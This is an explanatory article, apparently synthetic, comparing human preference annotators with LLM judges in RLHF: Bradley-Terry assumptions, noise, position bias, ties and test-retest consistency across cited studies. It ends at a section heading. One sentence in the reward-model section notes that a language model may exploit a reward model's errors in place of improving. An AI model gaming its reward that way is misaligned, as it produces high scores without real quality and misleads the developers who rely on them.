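# Do simulated annotators reproduce the noise, intransitivity and context-dependence of human preferences?

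## Pairwise preferences, reward models and simulated annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when no program can check an answer, for example when judging whether an explanation is clear. Most of these judgments are pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Collecting them from people is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a second language model instead. A language model prompted to make pairwise comparisons is called a model judge, and one that stands in for a human annotator is called a simulated annotator.

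A simulated annotator may pick the same winner as most people but still not reproduce how people choose. For example, it may always give the same answer on a pair that divides people. Whether this difference matters depends on how training uses the choices.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one item in a preference dataset. The prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response offers a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline, and the other suggests saying that you were busy and professors have to deal with it. The annotator prefers the apology, and the dataset stores the prompt, the winner and the loser.

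Real items are often closer than this. Developers generally want both responses to come from the model they are training or a closely related one, and two such responses can be almost identical in content. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints a pair of ChatGPT answers like this to show how noisy preference data can be. The "chosen" response is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. The rating scale also matters, because a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" allows a tie, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint and forces the annotator to pick a side. Developers then usually reduce either scale to A or B, which discards the strength of the preference.

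These bits train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Developers usually build one by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then adjusting the network until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the language model may exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians.

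The penalty also determines how scores affect behaviour. If the starting model gives response y with probability p0(y), the score of y is r(y), and the strength of the penalty is τ, then the best attainable model gives y a probability proportional to p0(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). With τ = 1, a one-point lead over another response multiplies the odds between the two by e, about 2.7, and a three-point lead multiplies them by about 20. The size of the gaps between scores therefore matters as well as the order of the scores. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it makes the same statistical assumptions about choice.

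### The Bradley-Terry model

That account is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score s and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Take three responses to one prompt, with sA = 1.5, sB = 0.5 and sC = 0. A leads B by 1, so A wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. B leads C by 0.5 and wins with probability 0.62. A leads C by 1.5 and wins with probability 0.82. The first two probabilities determine the third, because under this model the odds multiply along the chain (2.72 × 1.65 = 4.48), and odds of 4.48 to 1 are a probability of 0.82. Adding ten to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal differences in quality but never an absolute level. The score gap can also be estimated from observed choices. If 73 of 100 choices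 favour A over B, the estimated gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27), which is about 1.

Reward-modelling datasets seldom contain 100 choices on one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between anonymous models. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, whereas a response in a typical reward-modelling dataset appears in only one comparison. Because a reward model computes each score from features of the text, it can learn a single scoring function from thousands of single choices about different texts. But each pair still has only one recorded choice, which doesn't show how divided people would have been.

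The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. In the derivation that Sun and colleagues set out, a person's valuation of a response is its true score plus a personal bias, and the person always picks the response with the higher total. The only randomness is in which annotator receives the item. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula; a normal distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) likewise treats a label as one random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Zeng and colleagues start instead from a single decision maker whose perception of each option's value is partly random. A probability of 0.73 may therefore mean that 73% of people always choose A, or that everybody chooses A 73% of the time. With one label per pair, both situations produce the same dataset,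 and only asking the same people the same question again can distinguish them.

Either way, the model as developers use it assumes that:

- each response has one score, the same for every annotator;
- given the scores, every choice is independent of every other choice;
- the order in which the two responses appear makes no difference;
- neither do the other responses on offer, the wording of the instructions or the items that came before;
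- the scores stay the same over time.

In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert goes through the classical axioms that would justify reducing preferences to one number and concludes that "essentially none" of them hold in RLHF.

### Five ways in which choices depart from the model

Within-annotator noise is a change in one annotator's answer when the same comparison is repeated. The Bradley-Terry model allows for noise, but the amount depends only on the score gap. If all the randomness lies within annotators, two answers from the same person should differ 39% of the time at a gap of 1 (2 × 0.73 × 0.27) and 9% of the time at a gap of 3. The model does not fit an annotator who makes mistakes out of boredom on easy and hard items alike.

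Between-annotator disagreement occurs when people answer the same comparison differently. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model it, which gives each annotator a reliability β and multiplies the score gap, sA − sB, by it. At a gap of 1, an annotator with β = 2 chooses A 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. As long as β is positive, all annotators share one ranking and differ only in how closely they follow it, so the model cannot represent two groups with opposite preferences. If half the annotators always prefer the terse answer and half always prefer the full one, the two answers get equal fitted scores, just as they would if every annotator chose at random.

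Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. A simple model adds a constant b to the gap in favour of whichever response comes first. With b = 0.4 and a true gap of 1 in A's favour, A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. Randomising the order brings A's average win rate to 72%, close to the correct 73%, but turns the bias into extra noise in individual labels.

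An intransitive cycle is a set of choices in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It can arise when annotators attend to accuracy in one pair and to brevity in the next. Scores can't reproduce the cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If each of these three wins occurs 60% of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The formula also rules out milder irregularities, because it implies strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates (0.82 against 0.73 in the example above).

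The remaining departure is that preferences vary with circumstances. A context effect is a change in the preference between two options caused by other options, framing or earlier items. Drift is a change in an annotator's standards over a session or longer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists instruction wording, label design, presentation order and interface among the influences on disagreement between annotators, and notes that models of disagreement rarely represent them. Drift is a practical problem because, as Lambert notes, developers collect a label once and go on training on it later.

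### Forms of simulated annotator

Much of the appeal of simulated annotators is that they cost less than human ones. Lambert describes a human-data contract of about $500,000 as small, and says many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. There is no public figure for how much of the preference data behind the leading models comes from people.

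The simplest simulated annotator is one model with one fixed prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a judge that receives a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. If the model always returns its most probable output, a repeated question gets the same reply, apart from small numerical differences between runs. This removes nearly all within-annotator noise, and using a single judge eliminates between-annotator disagreement. Position bias, cycles and sensitivity to wording can remain, because they come from how the model processes the prompt. Zheng and colleagues' conservative remedy for position bias is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

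Repeated sampling puts noise back. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose the judge's reply is just the token A or the token B, with logits zA and zB. The chance of A is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(zA − zB)/T)),

which is the Bradley-Terry curve again, with 1/T in the role of the reliability β. With a logit gap of 4, the judge answers A 98% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 2. A designer can therefore turn the overall level of noise up or down. Temperature cannot, however, make the judge waver on the particular pairs where people waver, since that depends on the logits. (A judge that writes out its reasoning before it answers can also vary in the reasoning, and the simple formula no longer applies.) Nor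 does averaging over many samples cure everything: *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that a preference for the first position can still skew the majority verdict.

A panel of different models, or of one model under different prompts, produces between-annotator disagreement. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for research on RLHF methods, uses 13 annotators that differ in the underlying model, the prompt format, the worked examples in the prompt and the number of comparisons per query. It then flips 25% of the choices at random to imitate the inconsistency of individual people. The flip rate is the same for obvious pairs and close ones, so a response that all 13 annotators reject still wins a quarter of the time, whereas Bradley-Terry noise decreases as the gap between responses grows. The panel's own disagreements come from differences in training and prompt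 format, and there is no guarantee that they occur on the pairs that people disagree about.

Persona prompts are meant to reproduce disagreement between people directly, by instructing the model to answer as a person with stated traits or history. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and treated their output as if it came from human raters, though the personas scored single responses instead of comparing pairs. In principle, personas can vary in any taste or value that a designer can describe. A persona prompt does not make one simulated person inconsistent from one occasion to the next, which requires sampling, and it adds tiredness or haste only if the designer specifies them.

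None of these designs produces drift over a session by default. When a judge handles each comparison in a fresh query, the prompt contains nothing from earlier items. A designer can include earlier items by sending several comparisons at once or keeping a running history. Over longer periods, a judge changes when its provider replaces the underlying model, but that change is abrupt, unlike the gradual shift in a person's standards.

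### Label quality and behavioural fidelity

How much of this variation a simulator should have depends on its purpose. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of human annotation. Researchers mostly want one target per item and care about the signal that annotators share, but some studies examine the disagreement itself. The first use requires label quality, which means that the simulator gives the best label, while the second requires behavioural fidelity, which means that it chooses as human annotators would, with their splits and inconsistencies.

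A judge can do well on label quality and badly on fidelity. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B. A judge that always answers A gives the majority label and agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen annotators agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The constant judge scores higher because it never gives the minority answer. A judge that answered A on a random 70% of trials would reproduce the population's split but would agree with a randomly chosen annotator only 58% of the time. Selecting judges by their agreement with people therefore favors the constant judge over the one that reproduces the split.

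Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, since any rescaling that keeps the order picks out the same best response. This is a reason to be content with label quality. The argument is sound when the reward model chooses the best of several candidates, but weaker for training under a penalty, where the exponential formula makes behaviour depend on the size of each reward gap. The human choices in the example imply a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, while a judge that always answers A implies no finite gap.

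Fidelity matters for another reason in research on training methods. Dubois and colleagues wanted to use simulated labels to compare methods cheaply and apply the conclusions to human data, not to train a good model. They therefore required their simulator to reproduce annotators' inconsistencies as well as their verdicts.

The same split appears in how researchers vet a judge. Omar and colleagues collect at least three human labels for each item, replace one with the judge's label, and compare agreement in the mixed and all-human panels. When the goal is label quality, the judge passes if the test rules out a loss of agreement larger than a small margin, by default a tenth of the human disagreement. A gain in agreement is welcome. For studies of annotators' differing perspectives, they offer an equivalence version that also fails a judge that raises agreement by more than the margin, reasoning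 that such a judge hides the variation among annotators. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) likewise asks whether a model can replace a person in a group of annotators without significantly changing the group's behaviour.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) call a judge "super-consistent" when its agreement with people is more than one standard deviation above the human average. They leave open whether this means greater reliability or oversimplification. Their judges graded answers against a reference answer, and consistency is more clearly desirable in that task than in matters of taste.

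This kind of equivalence is still a modest standard of fidelity, because agreement is a single number for a whole set of items. A judge could match it while being consistent on items where people split and erratic on items where they nearly all agree. The number also does not show whether the judge's choices form cycles or change with the order of the responses.

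## How often people and model judges change their answer when a comparison is repeated or reversed

Researchers usually check an annotator's consistency by showing the same comparison twice, a procedure called test-retest. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that this uses up human annotators' time on items they have already judged. Retesting a model judge takes one more query, and far more measurements exist for models than for people.

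A comparison can be repeated with the two responses in the same order or in reverse order. If the order is the same, a changed answer is within-annotator noise. If the order is reversed, a changed answer can come from noise, position bias or both. Many studies run only the reversed version.

### Separating noise from position bias

Suppose an annotator picks A with probability p each time, and earlier answers have no influence on later ones. Two answers match if both are A, which has probability p², or both are B, which has probability (1 − p)², so

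P(two answers match) = p² + (1 − p)².

If a person or model gives their usual answer with probability p, independently each time, two answers to the same comparison match 50% of the time at p = 0.5, 68% at p = 0.8, and about 90% at p = 0.95. Some papers use "flip rate" for the share of repeats that don't match, while *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses it for the share of answers that differ from the majority answer. At p = 0.8 the first rate is 32% and the second is 20%, so flip rates that use different definitions have to be converted before they can be compared.

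Position bias shifts p. If d is the score gap in A's favour, as before, and b is the bias towards the first response, the log-odds of choosing A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second. For a fairly close pair and a strong bias (d = 0.5, b = 1), the annotator picks A 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. If the annotator sees the same order twice, the answers match about 62% of the time (70% with A first, 53% with A second). If the order is reversed, they match 42% of the time, which is the chance of picking A both times (0.82 × 0.38) plus the chance of picking B both times (0.18 × 0.62). Without any bias, the match rate would be 53% in either case. Position bias therefore raises agreement between same-order repeats, and a researcher who never changes the order will mistake this increase for reliability.

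A study that repeats comparisons in both the same order and the reversed order can separate the effect of order from noise. Let p1 be the chance of choosing A when it comes first and p2 the chance when it comes second. The same-order match rate, averaged over the two orders, minus the reversed match rate equals (p1 − p2)². In the example, that is 0.44², or 19 percentage points.

A study that only reverses the order can instead test whether an annotator favours one position overall. The annotator in the example picks the response shown first both times on 51% of trials and the response shown second both times on 7%. The difference of 44 points equals p1 − p2. Pure noise would make the two rates equal. This test works on people as well as models. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), for example, set up a human version with 15 pairs of outputs for each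 of 25 instructions, followed by the same pairs in reverse. Equal rates do not rule out an effect of order, because an annotator could favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others. Only the squared measure would detect that.

Graded scores allow a simpler calculation. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, scores each pair in both orders. It takes half the difference between the two scores as the real difference between the agents and half their sum as the effect of order. If each score is the margin in favour of whichever response comes first, the two scores in the example are 1.5 and 0.5, so the real difference d is 0.5 and the order effect b is 1.

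### How consistently people repeat a choice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer used stored facts about the person and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%).

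Participants kept their original preference in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when it was strong ("much better") and in 17 of 29 (59%) when it was slight. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but chance could account for the 15-point gap, which has a standard error of about 11 points even if all the answers were independent.

Annotators who chose the preferred response with probability 0.8 on every pair would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, the overall rate. So would people who were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. Two answers per pair are not enough to distinguish these populations, but a reward model fitted to the first would have a score gap of about 1.4 on every pair, while one fitted to the second would have very large gaps on 36% of the pairs and none on the rest.

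Some of the 32% may not be noise. People can change their minds in three days, and a move to "about the same" would also count as a change. The description of the repeat session does not give the display order, so position bias may have contributed. Near-identical answers probably do not explain the changes, because for each participant, the researchers chose the 15 pairs out of 100 in which memory made the most substantial difference. But whether an answer should mention one's job or family is a matter of taste, and some participants may have had no settled view.

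Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers evaluated their reward model only on the strong ones, which left 291 of 673 strict preferences. This gives a cleaner test of the reward model but removes the pairs on which people are least consistent.

People looked steadier in another experiment, on a different task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate on a five-point scale how similar two responses were overall, in form and in meaning. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, in reverse order and with at least 12 other items in between. Annotators gave exactly the same rating in 16 of the 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point.

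An exact match is less likely by chance on a five-point scale than between two options, so these annotators were quite stable. But they repeated the ratings in the same sitting, when they may still have remembered their answers. They were also rating similarity, which is symmetrical, so they had no chance to favour one item because of its position. The result shows that careful people can repeat a rating, and it does not contradict the 68% for preferences over three days.

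Both human samples are too small to calibrate a simulator. AlpacaFarm flips 25% of choices at random, which would give a match rate of 62.5% if its annotators were otherwise deterministic. That is within sampling error of 68%. The split between strong and slight preferences is weak evidence that the rate at which people change their answers, unlike AlpacaFarm's flip rate, is not uniform.

### Position bias in people

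Few studies measure position bias in human annotators, and most of the evidence is indirect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons, annotators preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. The paper suggests that the response people read last may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

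*HelpSteer2-Preference* calls its annotators' 5.1-point lean small compared with the 25% to 75% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 and Claude, but the two figures measure different things. Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of the responses and counted the pairs on which the judge followed the position. The 5.1 points is the net lean across a dataset in which people saw each pair in only one order. If annotators favoured the first response on some pairs and the second on others, the net lean would be small even if order often decided the answer.

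*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgments on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. On four of the five criteria, annotators chose response A over response B in 58% to 64% of the cases where they did not declare a tie. Each pair was judged once, by a single annotator, so here too the preference for A could reflect its position or the quality of the models that supplied it.

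Randomising the positions removes that second explanation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomised them in *PRISM-X*, where 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four models side by side and judged them. The researchers then had GPT-4o role-play each participant in the same experiment. People leaned mildly towards responses further to the right, while the simulated participants strongly favoured the first position.

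This is the most direct comparison of position bias in people and simulated participants, because the design was the same for both. However, it used four responses at a time rather than two, and the simulated participants steered their conversations to different topics. Even so, a detailed persona prompt evidently did not replace the model's own position bias with the person's. On individual judgments, the simulations also fell far below a baseline that Kirk and colleagues derived from how consistent people were with themselves.

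### Asking a model judge the same question again

A model judge's verdicts can change between runs even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token (greedy decoding). In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons at this setting. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least stable, with a flip rate of 5% to 10%.

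These averages combine stable and unstable comparisons. Gemini's flip rate was about 40% on the comparisons where it changed its answer at least once, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight accounted for all the instability. Arena-Hard also compares recent models with a fixed early version of GPT-4, so most of its comparisons are probably easier than those in reward modelling, which are usually between two answers from the same model.

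Ayyagari lists several causes that earlier work had documented, but did not isolate them. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server changes the order when it processes requests in different batches. Some models also send each token through only part of the network, and other people's requests can influence which part. These small differences can change the verdict only when two tokens are almost equally probable. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, one changed word early in the reasoning can also lead to a different argument.

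Raising a model's temperature makes its verdicts more random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers, 50 times each, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the pair. Leaving ties aside, this means that two verdicts on the same pair would match between 76% and 86% of the time, depending on how evenly the disagreements were spread across pairs. They were spread unevenly, with an average of 2.9% of verdicts differing from the majority on 14 of the pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. At temperature zero, the overall average fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The experiment shuffled the order of the responses on every trial, so all these figures include position bias as well as noise.

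Other estimates cover a similar range. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier test-retest work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on the MT-Bench questions, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. If there were two possible verdicts, any two runs would match 74% of the time on average.

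At temperature 1, some judges come close to the 68% consistency that people reached over three days. However, no one measured both on the same items, and the judges' repeated answers were not separated by three days. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compares its judges' 86% consistency with the 81% agreement among human annotators on MT-Bench. This comparison is less suitable because the 86% describes repeated answers from the same judge, while the 81% describes agreement between different people, who can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent.

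*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative measurements, which cover both repeated and reversed comparisons. Four model judges chose between two summaries of the same *Guardian* science article. All the summaries were about a tenth of the article's length, because the longer summary had won 74% of the time when length was not controlled. For 50 of the 200 articles, the researchers sent each prompt three times and, within each pass, compared the judges' choices between the two summary orders. The table gives the results when the judges had to pick a winner and the article came after the summaries in the prompt.

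| Judge | Verdicts that changed in the same order | Pairs whose winner changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

GPT-4o-mini was the most consistent of the four judges when a comparison was repeated in the same order, with a match rate of 98%, but it was the least consistent, or close to it, when the order was reversed.

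The table also shows that greedy decoding no longer guarantees stable answers. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b are reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before answering. GPT-5-mini's interface has no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b samples during its reasoning at any temperature setting. Both changed their answers between calls several times more often than the two models without a reasoning phase.

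Stability is also weak evidence that a judge is right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models each scored 300 responses three times. The models gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of responses, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. The study used scores for single responses, so the result applies to pairwise comparisons only by analogy.

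### Reversing the order for a model judge

On the full set of 200 articles, each judge compared 1,200 pairs of summaries under each of two prompt layouts, with the article either before or after the summaries. The share of pairs whose winner changed when the two summaries were swapped ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

The direction of the bias depended on the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1%. With the article last, it picked the first in both orders on 7% and the second on 26%. A designer who measures a judge's bias with one prompt and corrects for it in another may therefore increase the bias.

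Order can affect a model's choices even when the model has almost no overall lean toward either position. With the article last, GPT-OSS-120b picked the first-listed summary in both orders on 11% of pairs and the second-listed on 12%. But its answers changed 6 to 11 percentage points more often after a swap than after an identical repeat. By the relation above, that gap is the average of (p1 − p2)², so order did affect its choices, but in opposite directions on different pairs, and the effects cancelled out.

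Lowering the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) stops a swap from changing the winner on clear pairs but guarantees a change on close ones. The judge then always picks the answer that the log-odds favour, so a swap changes the winner exactly when the position bias b is larger than the quality gap d. On the earlier pair, with d = 0.5 and b = 1, the match rate after a swap would fall from 42% to zero. On a clearer pair with d = 1.5, it would rise from 60% to 100%. If a developer randomises the order and asks once, each answer in a close pair has a 50% chance of being labelled the winner, even though the judge would repeat its choice every time in the same order.

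Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve model judges on all their response pairs. On average, the judges gave the same verdict after the two responses were swapped in 64.8% of cases, ranging from 31% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. They picked whichever response came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second on 4.2%, an imbalance that pure noise would not produce. Most of the remaining changes were between a tie and a preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13% of its verdicts but fully reversed its preference in only about 3% of comparisons.

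The 64.8% is not directly comparable with the rates for summaries because Mikhailov and colleagues allowed ties and averaged over five criteria, including safety, on which the human annotators called 94.6% of pairs tied. They also collected only one answer per order, so their figure includes ordinary noise. Position bias evidently depends on both the judge and the task, since GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response in the multilingual test but the second summary under both layouts in the other study.

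Older results also show that verdicts change more often when the two answers are close in quality. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of 80 questions when it compared ChatGPT with Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. The rate was 5.0% when it compared Vicuna with the much weaker Alpaca-13B. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as judges of summaries. After the order was reversed, the largest chose the same position again in 18% of cases and the smallest in 56%. Larger models were less biased within that family, but the 2026 results on closely matched summaries show that newer models still have this bias.

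### What changes when the judge may declare a tie

When an annotator who sees no difference has to choose one response, position can decide the answer. Allowing ties should reduce this effect, and people do use the option. Annotators in *PRIMEAPE* called 13.8% of pairs tied on overall quality and 72.4% on truthfulness, and participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* rated 18% of pairs "about the same". Mikhailov and colleagues found that model judges declare ties far less often than people do.

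Zarei and colleagues reran their comparisons with an "Equal" option. DeepSeek almost never used it, while GPT-5-mini used it for up to 26% of verdicts. Reversals became less common in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But total disagreement between the two orders, which also includes pairs the judge called a tie in only one order, rose in six of the eight. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but another 26.4% now switched between a tie and a preference.

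The tie option also affected which side won. Among comparisons where a judge picked a winner under both versions of the prompt, between 10% and 24% had a different winner once the prompt mentioned ties. DeepSeek's disagreement between orders rose from 53.2% to 69.8% with the article first, although it chose "Equal" at most once. The two reasoning models changed nearly as many verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, so most of their changes could be noise. The other two models hardly ever changed a verdict under an identical prompt, so the new wording was responsible for their changes.

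One remedy reduced disagreement between the two orders in every setting. The judge first wrote an analysis of each summary, then compared the two on four separate criteria, with ties allowed. Disagreement fell by 44% to 65% relative to using the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. Much of this reduction came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and named the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. The study used no human labels, so it is unknown whether people would also call the tied pairs equal.

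How often a model judge declares a tie also depends on settings that have no human counterpart. On the same summaries, GPT-OSS-120b returned "Equal" in 12.7% of verdicts at low reasoning effort and 2.3% at high effort. A designer could tune this setting to match the overall human tie rate, but that would not ensure that the model declares ties on the same pairs as people.

### Whether people and judges waver on the same pairs

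If a simulated annotator were inconsistent on the same pairs as people, its inconsistency would help indicate how close a pair is. There is some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues grouped their examples by the gap between the scores that GPT-4 gave the two responses, and found that swapping the order of the responses led to conflicting verdicts more often when the gap was smaller. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found more instability in writing, coding and reasoning than in factual questions, but with two to four questions per category the differences were not statistically significant. In both cases the judge's own behaviour defines which pairs are close or hard, so the results do not show that people find the same pairs difficult.

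Wang and colleagues come closer to a test with their human labels. Three of the researchers independently judged the ChatGPT and Vicuna answers, and each matched the final majority on only 69% to 76% of questions. People therefore disagreed about the same match-up on which GPT-4 was so sensitive to order. However, these rates are calculated over the whole set of questions and measure differences between people, not how often one person changes their answer.

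The researchers then replaced GPT-4's verdict with the human majority on the 20% of questions where its repeated verdicts were most mixed. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, which implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on about 9 of those 16 questions, compared with 21 of the other 64. Mixed verdicts therefore helped to locate GPT-4's errors, but they don't necessarily show which questions divide people, who may be unanimous on a question where GPT-4's verdicts vary.

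Zarei and colleagues tested whether similarity in meaning between the two summaries in a pair explained the reversals. Similarity averaged 0.876 for pairs on which a judge changed its answer and 0.868 for the rest, a negligible difference. They suggest that judges fall back on position when they can find little difference in quality. The similarity comparison is limited because nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases of one another, and two very similar texts can still differ in one important fact. They also cite a 2012 study in which human assessors scored identical summaries inconsistently, but nobody has checked whether people change their answers on these pairs.

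The multilingual test contains some evidence against a shared pattern. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five judges that agreed best with people all gave the same verdict and contradicted the human label. In 57% of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. The judges' agreement on such pairs does not reflect how close the annotator found the two options. Each pair had only one human label, so some of the ties may be noise.

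None of these studies repeated the same pairs with both people and models. A proper comparison would require several answers per pair from each annotator, in both orders, to check whether the pairs with a human p near 0.5 also have a model p near 0.5. Average flip rates are not enough, because they do not show which pairs' answers changed.

Even if the rates were equal, they could have different causes. Suppose people have no position bias and choose A with p = 0.8 on every pair, so that 32% of their answers change after a swap. A greedy judge would have the same reversal rate if its position bias exceeded the quality gap on 32% of pairs. Collecting more answers would distinguish these cases. The majority of eleven answers from one person would match that person's usual choice on almost 99% of pairs. Eleven answers from the judge in one order would all be the same, even on the pairs where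 position decided the answer.

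## Disagreement among people, disagreement among simulated people, and what agreement scores hide

Some of the disagreement between people is only the noise within each of them. Suppose one annotator picks A with probability p and another picks A with probability q. They give different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If each of them judges the pair twice, the average rate at which they change their own answers is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves (p − q)², so

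disagreement between two people = average rate of changing one's own answer + (p − q)².

The first term is noise and the second is a lasting difference in preference between people. If 70% of all answers on a pair favour A, two people disagree 42% of the time whether each person picks A with 70% probability every time or 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. Asking each person twice distinguishes the two cases, because people change their own answers 42% of the time in the first and never in the second.

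The survey *Beyond Consensus* likewise separates random from systematic variation. It cites work in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, two people with identical preferences would disagree on a quarter of the items. The survey also describes lasting differences between annotators. Agreeable annotators tend to rate more leniently, and moral values affect what people find offensive. Group identity matters for some tasks, such as judging toxicity, but does not consistently explain differences on others, such as word similarity.

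### Two people and two model judges on the same proposals

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and model judges on the same material while testing a system that writes research proposals. Two researchers each ranked four anonymous proposals on ten topics, once for each of five qualities, such as novelty and clarity. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the proposals in pairs. The human rankings, converted into pairwise preferences, gave 150 comparisons between the new system and its rivals.

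The two people gave the same verdict, meaning they picked the same winner or both called a tie, in 44.0% of comparisons. The two models did so in 82.0%. The 95% confidence intervals, 30% to 58% and 79% to 85%, do not overlap.

Ties account for much of this gap. One researcher declared a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the quality, while the other researcher and both models did so in at most 17%. On clarity, the two researchers gave the same verdict only 20% of the time but never picked opposite winners. Over all five qualities, the researchers picked opposite winners in 10.0% of comparisons and the models did so in 6.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

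Some of the gap seems to remain when ties are excluded. In each pair of annotators, at least one declared a tie no more than 17% of the time, so both can have declared a tie in at most 17% of comparisons. So when both people named a winner, they agreed between 73% and 81% of the time, compared with 91% or 92% for the models. These ranges come from ten topics and one pair of people, and another pair might agree much more or less. The procedures also favoured the models, because each model verdict combined two answers, one for each order of the proposals, while each person ranked them once.

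### How much a persona prompt changes

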